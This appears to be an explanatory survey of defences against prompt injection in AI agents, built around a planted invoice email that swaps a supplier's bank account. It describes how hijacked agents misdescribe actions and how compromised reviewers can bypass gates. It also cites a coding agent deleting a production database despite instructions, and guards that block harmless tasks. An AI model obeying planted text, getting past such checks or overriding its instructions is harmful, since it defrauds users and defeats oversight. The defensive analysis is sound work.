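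When a prompt for one of those actions appeared, the third group approved it two thirds of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that they had already been careful. Yan treats this comparison cautiously, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw, and later recruits all joined this group instead of being randomly assigned. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that each prompt removed makes people more attentive to the rest.

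Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when a reviewer's attention runs out. An automatic guard scores each proposal for risk, lets the low scores run, and sends the rest to a person. The model gives the chance that this person judges a dangerous action correctly as

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the person has already reviewed, and C is their capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes until ℓ exceeds 25. Each further request then lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at ℓ = 65.

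A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run without review or if a tired reviewer approves it. Sending the reviewer more requests reduces the first risk but increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, chosen to include many hard cases. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

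The simulated result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. That fits poorly with Anthropic's data, in which testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If people start that low, showing them fewer approval prompts could stop at most a small share of dangerous actions, and they would also need a better prompt.

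### What the person needs to see

A permission prompt often contains only a command or a short description of the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user allows it to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Later the agent asks to send that auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

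Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
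| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to establish this. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from almost 20 points better to about 4 points worse, and the analysis was exploratory. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Real reviewers will also see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, and may become less alert as a result.

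The facts in the two fuller displays came from a recorder that captured the agent's tool calls and their effects. This matters because an agent that has accepted planted instructions may describe its actions misleadingly. For example, after reading an attacker's email, the agent might write the payment prompt as "Pay the supplier's October invoice, using their updated bank details". A trusted display shows the account number from the proposed call beside the one in the supplier register, with the date of that record's last change.

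However, a clearer display can create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned view of an agent's work raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger in their own design. In a separate test, the monitor that supplies their statements missed 7 of 120 violations and lacked the evidence to judge another 6. Their display lets the reviewer open the underlying events and shows where evidence is missing, but they have not yet tested whether people would catch an incorrect summary.

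### Tying the approval to one payment

Even if the bookkeeper reads a good display, calls the supplier and approves a payment to the correct account, the agent could still send a different payment if the approval is only a general "yes". One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent then did another.

The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* set out a remedy, which is to bind each approval to one exact effect on one exact state of the world. The agent first prepares the complete action, with its targets, values and timing, and the conditions that must hold. Ordinary code computes a digest of this description, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The person's approval then records:

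- the digest,
- the identity of the person who approved it,
- an expiry time, 15 minutes later in the example,
- a random number that the system accepts only once, so that nobody can use the approval again.

Just before the action runs, the code recomputes the digest and checks that the conditions still hold. If anything has changed, the action stops and needs a new approval. Afterwards the system records what actually happened, because the agent's own report isn't evidence. According to the slides, the system also shouldn't treat an unavailable approver as permission to go ahead.

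The system also needs proof that a person gave the approval. In the same Biometric Update article that warns about agents pressing their own approve button, Vuppala suggests a signed-in session for routine requests and, for riskier ones, something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey device or a biometric check. TechRadar goes further and recommends a physical key that signs the specific request. A passkey tap, biometric check or physical key can show that a person was present, but not that the person read the screen.

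Payment systems already do much of this. Since 2019, EU rules on payment authentication have required dynamic linking for most remote electronic payments. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If an attacker changes either one after the payer has confirmed the payment, the code becomes invalid.

OAuth, a standard that gives one application limited access to another on a user's behalf, has a similar extension called Rich Authorization Requests. An ordinary OAuth permission might be a broad label such as "payments". With the extension, the application can instead request permission to pay a stated amount to a stated account, and the user can approve those details. Vuppala cites it as a way to name one action on one resource. He adds that the organisation has to decide what a user may delegate, because the standard doesn't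 specify this, and that the system receiving the request has to enforce the limits.

For the October invoice, the payment service would build the approval screen itself from the proposed transfer. The bookkeeper would see the supplier, the amount, the full account number and a notice that this account differs from the one on file and appears only in an email. After calling the supplier, the bookkeeper would approve or refuse with a key that the agent cannot operate. An approval would cover only that account, amount and invoice, and would expire after a few minutes. Before sending the money, the service would check that the invoice was still unpaid and that nobody had changed the supplier's record in the meantime. If the connection failed and the agent tried again, the service would recognise the same approval and avoid paying twice.

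None of these mechanisms can correct a bad decision. If the bookkeeper approves the attacker's account without making the call, dynamic linking ensures that the money goes to exactly that account. Criminals were sending companies false bank details long before agents existed, and many people have paid them.

It may be better to involve the bookkeeper when someone wants to change the supplier's account in the register. The company pays this supplier every month, but the supplier might change banks once in ten years, so a phone call for each change is a reasonable burden. Monthly payments to the registered account could then run without asking the bookkeeper, provided ordinary code reliably stops payments to any other account. EU payment rules allow a similar arrangement, in which a bank must authenticate the customer when they add a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries but may skip that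 step for later payments to the same payee.

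## The view that fixed rules should approve actions

The bookkeeper can skip the monthly payments only if ordinary code stops every payment to an unregistered account. People who favour fixed rules would have code decide the agent's other risky proposals too. They assume that an attacker will eventually fool the agent, so they try to limit the harm a fooled agent can do.

A check written in code compares values. For the October transfer, it compares the proposed account number with the one in the supplier register. It doesn't process the email's sentence about "updated bank details", so making that sentence more persuasive doesn't help the attacker. The check also produces the same result at any time of day, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study.

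Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, treat the language model as an untrusted component that may suggest anything, and let a small set of ordinary programs make the decisions. They are not reassured by a defence that lets through only 5% of attacks, because a single success can leak a credential. Their concern is fair when an attacker can try many times, for example by sending a company a hundred invoices.

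Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes hard enforcement, where deterministic code applies a rule, from soft enforcement, where a model does. She calls one soft kind "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a developer writes the rule into a prompt and hopes the model complies. She blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She doesn't want code to enforce every rule, since some, such as a rule against flattering users, are too vague. A rule about which bank account to pay is much easier to write in code.

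### What a gate made of code can guarantee

Bhattarai and Vu express their guarantee as a theorem about what they call a command gate. The developer first lists a finite set of action types, with the kinds of value that each parameter may take. A function σ then gives a decision for each proposal:

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity, the session and any labels on the data. The model writes a proposal in a fixed format, and the gate evaluates σ. If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call.

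According to the theorem, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list, or one that σ denies. It holds under these conditions:

- σ is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer.
- Every action passes through the gate (complete mediation).
- No language model takes part in the decision.

Bhattarai and Vu interpret the theorem but give no written proof. The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions. If the gate runs only what σ allows and nothing can bypass the gate, nothing that σ denies can run. The theorem is still useful because it shows what engineers have to get right: the parser, the rules, the labelling of data, the adapters and the audit log.

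The guarantee doesn't cover harm from actions that σ allows. As Bhattarai and Vu point out, someone with permission to send email can send a harmful email. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the context is true, so σ would still allow a transfer to the attacker's account if that account were already in the supplier register.

They report no experiments, but they set targets for a working system, including no forbidden tool calls, fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked, and less than a 10% drop in completed tasks. They also concede that the gate is difficult to design.

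### A rule for the October transfer

Suppose the supplier is Hartwell Paper and its October invoice is for €4,200. The register gives an account ending in 1180, and the planted text gives one ending in 7734. A short rule for the transfer could look like this:

```
allow pay(supplier, amount, account) when
    task is "pay an invoice"
    and amount == open_order(supplier, "October").amount
    and account == register(supplier).account
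    and label(register(supplier).account) == trusted
otherwise deny
```

The agent proposes pay("Hartwell Paper", 4200, "…7734"), and the gate evaluates the conditions in order:

1. The user asked for an invoice payment, so the task matches.
2. The company's own order record shows €4,200 outstanding, so the amount matches.
3. The proposed account ends in 7734 and the registered one in 1180. They differ, so the gate denies the payment.

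The agent might try again and explain that the supplier has changed banks. The rule has no field for an explanation, so the gate still denies the payment. The agent might try to edit the register instead, but no rule allows that, and the gate denies anything that no rule allows. If the agent looks up the registered account and proposes a payment to 1180, the payment goes through and the attack fails.

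The fourth condition covers the case where an employee or another program has copied the new account number from the email into the register. The number would keep its untrusted label, and payments to it would stop until someone with the authority to endorse it did so.

If Hartwell Paper really had changed banks, the gate would also deny the transfer until someone confirmed the new account and updated the register. The rule protects only payments that go through the gate, so only the gate should hold the bank credentials.

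A company can write this rule by hand because it pays suppliers every month. A general assistant gets thousands of different requests, and a person or system has to produce the rules for each one and track which data is trusted.

### Rules over tools and arguments

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts the rules and ordinary code enforces them. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. The code applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent gets a message explaining the refusal and can continue with the user's task.

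The drafting model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. Some tasks need more permissions later. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on Alice's to-do list, nobody can know which tools it needs until it opens the list. Progent therefore lets a model propose changes to the policy during the task, and hostile text may well influence those proposals.

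To control the changes, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it permits no call the old policy didn't already permit. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement: without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

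The effect on the October invoice depends on the initial policy. Suppose it lets the agent read the supplier's email but not make payments. After the agent opens the email, the drafting model proposes allowing a payment to the account ending in 7734. The solver detects that this would expand the agent's permissions, and Progent holds the change until an approver accepts it. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects everything.

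The initial policy could plausibly allow one payment to any account, because the request named none. If the drafting model then proposes, after the email, to restrict payments to account 7734, Progent applies the change automatically because it removes permissions. The money goes to the attacker without any breach of monotonic confinement.

A company could prevent this with what Progent calls a generic policy, a rule that people write by hand and that task policies cannot override. The rule could forbid payments to any account outside a fixed list.

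*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside critique, warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax its restrictions. The solver check addresses this risk well where expansions need real approval. But in their main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the approver accept every expansion.

Even so, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with instructions planted in tool outputs. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Because the approver accepted everything, these results are mostly evidence that GPT-4o drafted sensible rules, and they provide little evidence of how much protection monotonic confinement adds.

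### Labels that travel with the data

An integrity label can follow the planted account number through every step, so the final check doesn't depend on anyone recognising the email as hostile. This is a form of information-flow control, which Denning described in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built it into FIDES, a Microsoft agent design, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

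In the simplest version, each piece of data is labeled T for trusted or U for untrusted. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if all of them are. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two pieces merges their lists. The label on an account in the supplier register might list three people in finance, while the label on an email from outside could list anyone.

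Labels alone would make the agent nearly useless. Once it reads one email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every later proposal, because no one can reliably say which words in the context influenced the model. A rule that payments must be trusted would then block all payments, even to 1180. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the work. For the invoice, this happens as follows:

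1. The planning model reads the user's request, which has label T, and calls the email tool.
2. The email comes back with label U. FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to extract the account number. This model has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable, also with label U.
4. The planning model proposes a payment that refers to the account by its variable name. The decision to pay has label T, since the planning model never read the email, but the account argument has label U.
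5. Code fills in the account number, checks the labels against the policy and stops the payment.

The planning model can fetch the account from the register instead, and the policy will allow that payment. A policy can also set different requirements for different arguments. It might require a trusted account but accept an untrusted reference line, since a misleading reference does much less damage than a wrong account.

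FIDES can also limit how much an untrusted source contributes. The developer can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no, or to pick from a fixed list, and then let that answer influence an action. If the model must pick from a list of registered accounts, the email could at worst cause the payment to go to the wrong registered supplier. But even a yes or no answer can be dangerous if the question is whether the company has approved the invoice.

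The labels have to stay with the data when the agent copies it. If the agent saves the emailed account number to a spreadsheet and reads it back an hour later, the number still came from the attacker. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* makes it a separate requirement that a value introduced by hostile text not become authorized just because it reappears in the agent's later work.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with appropriate policies, stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, all the designs they compared, including FIDES, let practical attacks through, so hiding the email from the planning model is not enough by itself.

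With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra components reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Both models are now old, and these figures don't directly measure what a company would lose by moving from an unprotected agent to FIDES.

The design also assumes the attacker can't alter some parts of the system. FIDES treats the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later study of the same approach, also treats the programs behind the tools as trusted. A tool that labels outside text as trusted would defeat the check.

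### Fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* traces both designs to an idea that Simon Willison described in 2023. CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. For "Pay the October invoice", the plan might be:

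1. Find the supplier's October invoice.
2. Extract the amount and the account number.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

Planted text can't add a step to the plan. An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the plan contains no forwarding step and the quarantined model has no tools.

The October attack changes a value without adding a step. To catch such changes, CaMeL also records where each value came from, and code checks that record before the payment runs. The account number came from the email, so a policy that requires a registered account would stop the transfer. Without such a policy, CaMeL would follow its unaltered plan and pay the attacker.

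Fixed plans work badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads, as with Alice's to-do list. AuthGraph, a 2026 design described in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, relaxes this restriction. It draws up the expected steps in advance, allows limited replanning at set points, and specifies which tools may supply each sensitive argument. For the invoice, it could require the account number to come from a register lookup.

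### AgentCap: permission for a single payment

AgentCap applies Hardy's capabilities to agents. Before each tool call, code decides whether to issue a signed token for that action, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In *AgentCap*'s sample banking policy, a token for a transfer covers one call, expires after 30 seconds and is available only after the agent has checked the balance. The agent must also declare a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. The declaration is weak evidence because the model writes it, and an agent misled into believing it was paying a bill would declare that purpose.

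For the October transfer, the important line in that policy binds the recipient. When a policy binds an argument, the code rejects any value supported only by untrusted content. An account number that appears in both the email and the supplier register would pass, because the register supports it independently. A plain label on the value itself would be stricter, because it would block even a correct account number if the agent had copied it from the email.

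A policy author still has to bind the right field, which here is the account and not the supplier's name.

AgentCap also limits repeated attempts. Each agent's trust score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each denial or other anomaly. Under the default settings, an agent loses its permission to write after two anomalies in a row, and after three, AgentCap revokes everything the agent holds. If planted text kept making an agent attempt the same forbidden payment, the agent would soon be unable to pay anyone.

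*AgentCap* reports these attack success rates, each from a single run:

| Model | AgentDojo, undefended | AgentDojo, with AgentCap | InjecAgent, undefended | InjecAgent, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 12.0% | 0% |

InjecAgent is a second benchmark of planted instructions. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points across the four settings. People wrote the policies for each domain using the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the tests. Knowing the tasks in advance probably helped limit the drop.

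Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others succeeded because the policy left an argument unbound or didn't mark a field as untrusted.

### ActGov: checking the rules before use

A rule can be wrong from the start, and people reading a long policy can easily miss a gap left by a combination of rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to look for such gaps before deployment. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and examples of attacks. The solver then searches for any situation that the rules would permit but a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules and the search starts again. In the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, people reviewed the results, and the researchers then froze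 the policy.

Progent uses a solver to determine whether a change adds permissions. ActGov's solver can check whether the whole policy meets a requirement, such as "never pay an account that came from untrusted content". The proof covers only the situations that ActGov's facts can describe and the requirements that somebody wrote down.

When the agent proposes an action, ActGov first converts the proposal and its history into a short list of facts, each with a few possible values. Code then applies the frozen rules to those facts. Some facts, such as whether the task permits payments, come from system records. ActGov relies on a language model for others, including the origin of each argument.

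In the invoice case, the model has to classify the account number, and the options include "trusted task artifact" and "untrusted injected content". The user asked the agent to pay this invoice, so a model could reasonably treat its contents as trusted. The rule would then be applied correctly, but to a wrong classification. Zhang and colleagues recognise that this step depends on the model's understanding, and argue that a narrow question with fixed answers leaves less room for error. It probably does, but the decision no longer has the full protection of the command-gate theorem, because a model supplies part of the context for σ.

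### The same policy as a prompt and as a guard

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether enforcement in code adds anything to good instructions. Like *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, it holds that what an agent reads cannot give it new authority. Authority must come from the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent, and each grant has a scope and an expiry.

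The guard converts each tool call into a standard description of the action, its target and its effect. It then checks whether the current authority covers the call. For sensitive actions, it also estimates the risk. If the estimate is high, the guard may ask the user, run the action in isolation or block it. But a low estimate can't authorize an action that the user's authority doesn't cover.

Qin and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, a set of 50 harmless and 100 malicious tasks involving code, files, finance, law and telecoms. They tested the agent without a defence, with the AIRGuard policy added to its prompt, and then with the full guard checking calls before they ran. In the prompt-only version, the model had to report what it would decide under the policy, but nothing forced it to comply.

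| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced by the guard | 4% | 75% |

With 100 malicious tasks, the difference between 22% and 17% could easily be chance. The drop to 4% is much less likely to be chance, and it supports Baracaldo's complaint about "Pretty Please" rules. But besides enforcing the wording of the prompt, the guard also tracked where content came from and checked for dangerous sequences of actions, so the gain doesn't come from enforcement alone.

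Half of the malicious tasks were direct requests for something harmful rather than instructions planted in outside content. The results combine the two kinds, so they don't show how much the guard helped against prompt injection.

The guard also reduced completion of the 50 harmless tasks by 11 percentage points, or five to six tasks. A model acting as judge marked the agent as clearly overdefensive on 6% of harmless tasks, for instance because it refused a legitimate request. The rest of the loss must have other causes, perhaps blocked steps that the agent couldn't work around. With three other models, the full guard reduced task completion on DTAP-150 by 12 to 18 points.

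A guard can block an attack without detecting it. In one case from a different benchmark, hostile material was intended to make the agent produce a false ranking of vendors. The guard blocked the agent from opening one file of vendor data but allowed it to read the other seven documents. The agent never produced the ranking, and Qin and colleagues credit the one refusal with disrupting the attack. That counts as a success, but the guard might also have blocked the file for an honest user who wanted a vendor ranking.

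### The cost in unfinished work

A system that blocks everything is perfectly safe from bad payments, so attack rates mean little without the number of tasks that the agent still completes. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these designs on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. They report these results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model:

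| Defence | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL, adapted | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it for their tests, which may partly explain this result. Still, a design that fixes its plan in advance is likely to struggle on tasks where outside content determines the next step.

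Progent did well on AgentDojo but lost most of its usefulness on AgentDyn. Its results also depend heavily on the model that drafts the rules. On AgentDojo, it reduced task completion by about 6 percentage points with DeepSeek-v4-pro and about 27 with the weaker GPT-4o mini. *AgentCap* reports a similar problem with GPT-4o, whose rules often allowed only the argument values it had predicted from the request and blocked legitimate calls with other values.

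The comparison favours ActGov because its policies were derived from half of the attack cases in each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested on the other half, but they split the cases by pairs of user task and attack, so the same user task could appear in both halves. The attack rates are also hard to compare with those in other papers, because AgentDojo attacks succeeded against undefended agents 3% to 7% of the time in these tests, but 33% to 46% of the time in AgentCap's.

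ActGov's policies worked poorly on benchmarks they weren't developed for, because the rules refused what they didn't cover. When Zhang and colleagues used their AgentDojo policy on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 60.0% under the policy developed for AgentDyn. When they used the AgentDyn policy on AgentDojo, the share fell from 75.5% to 22.4%.

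An accounts department can probably accept that, since supplier payments are much alike and staff can adjust the rules over time. It would be much harder to accept in a general assistant that encounters new tools every week, and its users would be tempted to switch the rules off.

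## The view that a model may refuse but not grant on its own

A company with a payment rule can also have a model review the payments the rule permits. The model may notice something the rule doesn't cover, such as the user cancelling the order in a later message. If the model can only refuse, its mistakes may delay good payments but can't send money anywhere the rule forbids.

### Two ways to combine a rule and a model

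Let R be the set of proposals that a rule permits, and M the set that a model approves. Suppose ordinary code runs a proposal only if the rule permits it AND the model approves it. The proposals that can run are then

R ∩ M ⊆ R

whatever M contains. In the worst case, an attacker controls the model's verdicts completely and it approves everything. The company then has the same protection as if it had used the rule alone.

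If the code runs a proposal when either the rule permits it or the model approves it, a model compromised by prompt injection can let through everything the agent proposes.

| Rule permits | Model approves | Runs under AND | Runs under OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

In the October invoice case, the rule forbids the payment to the account ending in 7734 because the register lists 1180. If the model accepts the email's new bank details, the payment still fails under AND but goes to the attacker under OR. If the agent instead proposes a payment to 1180 and the model wrongly refuses it, Hartwell Paper has to wait for its money under AND but gets paid under OR.

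The same logic limits the error rates, even if the rule and the model tend to fail on the same cases. Under AND, a harmful proposal runs only if both let it through, so the combined miss rate is at most the lower of their two miss rates. A harmless proposal stops if either blocks it, so the combined false block rate is at least the higher of their two false block rates and at most their sum. Under OR, the miss rate and the false block rate swap limits.

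The guarantee holds only if R, the set of actions the rules permit, stays fixed while the model works. A captured model that can edit the rules or the supplier register can enlarge R and then approve the payment. R must also be reasonably small. If the rules only list forbidden actions, R includes everything the list omits, and the model's approval is enough to authorize any of it.

### Where Codex and Claude Code stand

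In Codex, an action runs if the sandbox permits it or the reviewer approves it, which is the OR form. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is true of the standing settings, since an approval doesn't add a writable folder or turn on network access for later commands. But when the reviewer approves an action that the sandbox would have stopped, Codex runs it, so the reviewer grants permission for that action, just as the person it replaced did.

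Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can deny an action, require a prompt or allow it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the current documentation. Leaving prompts and a few exceptions aside, an action runs if

no deny rule matches AND (an allow rule matches OR it is read-only or a project edit OR the classifier approves)

The first part is an AND because a deny rule holds in every mode, even the one that switches off prompts, and the classifier can't lift it. The part in brackets is an OR. An action that no rule mentions passes the first gate automatically, so the decision is left to the classifier, which Anthropic calls "a second gate".

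| Action | What decides |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: matches a deny rule | Code refuses |
| Claude Code: matches an ask rule | A person |
| Claude Code: matches a narrow allow rule | Code grants |
| Claude Code: falls under a "hard denial" | The classifier has to recognise it and refuse |
| Claude Code: shell command or web request that no rule covers | The classifier grants or refuses |
| Codex: stays inside the sandbox | Code grants |
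| Codex: crosses the sandbox boundary | The reviewer grants or refuses |

Unlike a deny rule, a hard denial depends on the classifier's judgment. A limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker still, because the classifier looks for it in the transcript at each check, and it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long transcript. A deny rule can't disappear like this, but it has to match the command as written, and an agent can often write the same operation in several ways.

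The classifyAllShell setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, including those an allow rule would have let through. It does this by suspending the allow rules, so the classifier's approval is sufficient by itself. The setting therefore doesn't create the AND form, which requires approval from both the rules and the classifier. Another mode, dontAsk, refuses anything that hasn't been permitted in advance, but no classifier reviews what the rules permit.

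An organisation can still prevent the classifier from authorising payments. If it marks a connector (a link to an outside service, such as a bank) as requiring approval, Claude Code prompts the user directly, even when an allow rule matches. The setting doesn't apply to every kind of session, so the organisation would need to check that it applies wherever its agents can make payments.

### Chrome's critic

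Google's browser agent includes a reviewing model whose main power is to veto actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that a planning model reads web pages and proposes each action. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of the proposed action and vetoes it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The planner then revises its plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

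The critic's approval isn't enough for an action to run, because Chrome also limits the agent to certain origins (roughly, website addresses). The design has one set of origins that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A hijacked agent on a recipe site can't act in the user's logged-in bank account unless the bank's origin is in the second set. Google's first version tracked only the second set.

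A model can enlarge these sets while the agent works. When the planner proposes visiting a new origin, a variant of the critic decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The critic and its variant seem likely to share weaknesses, so one attack might get past both.

Chrome has narrower checks written in code. One allows a web address composed by the model only if it is a known public one, because an invented address could carry private data out. Another requires the user to confirm before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks.

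For the October invoice, the user would probably have to confirm the visit to the bank. Because the user had asked for a payment, the critic would then be unlikely to veto a proposed one. Parker writes that before the payment goes through, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or let the user finish. Berschadski (2026) is firmer in *Future Mode Part 2*, telling Google's business customers that Chrome requires human approval for payments, contracts and mass emails.

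The user gives final approval for every payment that Chrome recognises. But Parker says that a mix of fixed and model-based checks triggers the request for confirmation, and these checks might miss an unusual payment page. Neither he nor Berschadski says how often they miss one.

### Parallax

Parallax is a design that assumes an attacker already controls the agent. In the version that Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built and tested, the agent can't open files or run commands. It sends proposals to a separate program, which checks them in stages:

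1. Code applies written rules, which deny an action, allow it or send it for further review.
2. If no rule settles the matter, 37 hand-written patterns and a small trained classifier examine the action. Either can block it.
3. A separate language model judges actions that a rule refers to it, along with those where the classifier has an uncertain suspicion.
4. A person decides any case that is still open. If nobody answers within five minutes, the program refuses the action.

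An error at any stage also blocks the action. The patterns and the classifier form an AND because both must pass an action, and no later stage can override a denial by the rules. But an action that no rule mentions can run if the later stages pass it, so Parallax comes close to the AND form without fully adopting it.

Fokou tested the checks by sending them 280 harmful proposals directly, without first trying to fool an agent. The default configuration blocked 277 of them and none of 50 harmless actions. The language model had judged all three missed actions acceptable.

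In the default configuration, seven kinds of action skip the trained classifier and go to the language model. A stricter configuration let the classifier block these too. It blocked all 280 attacks, but also 18 of the 50 harmless actions. Fokou attributes 14 of those false blocks to the classifier, which had learned to recognise hostile text and often mistook ordinary emails and files for it. The other four came from the language model, whose verdicts vary between runs.

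Fokou ran these tests on his own system. After early runs exposed gaps, he added deny rules and 17 patterns, so the final rules were fitted to the attacks they were tested on. None of the harmless actions were blocked, but there were only 50 of them, so the true rate of false blocks could still be several percent. Fokou says Parallax remains safe without the language model, but in his breakdown that model settled 73 of the 280 attacks.

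### Limits set by the operating system

Parallax checks the command that starts a script but doesn't analyse the script's contents. Most checks on proposals have a similar problem, because the agent's harness can't control what a program does once it is running. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends limits enforced by the operating system, which apply to every process in the sandbox however it started.

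NVIDIA's security testers consider three limits mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the agent's working folder.
- Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

With such an outer bound, the agent and the reviewer can't open a forbidden connection even if both are captured. The limit on configuration files also helps keep R fixed. Those files can contain the agent's allowlists, as well as commands that start automatically, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA would require the user to edit the files by hand, with no option to approve a change through the agent's interface.

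A sandbox sets a fixed limit on an agent's actions only if the reviewer can't override it. In Codex, the reviewer can allow an action to run outside the sandbox, so a reviewer compromised by prompt injection could undo much of the sandbox's protection. Claude Code works similarly for network access. Sandboxed commands start with no access, but the agent can name the hosts a command needs, and if the classifier approves, that command can reach them. A company can add limits that the reviewer can't lift, as OpenAI does with its network policy for employees.

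Operating-system limits would do little about the October transfer, since a permitted connection to the bank looks the same whichever account number it carries.

### When to add a person

NVIDIA sorts actions into four tiers:

1. Some files outside the working folder are off limits, and neither a user's allowlist nor a manual approval can change that.
2. The agent may read and write freely in its working folder, except for configuration files.
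3. Specific operations that the agent needs elsewhere, such as reading one particular key, can go on an allowlist.
4. Everything else is refused unless a person approves that particular case.

An approval in the fourth tier should cover only one action. NVIDIA doesn't consider it adequate to approve an action once and let it run repeatedly. A company that had a model give these approvals instead of a person would be using the OR form again for every action in this tier.

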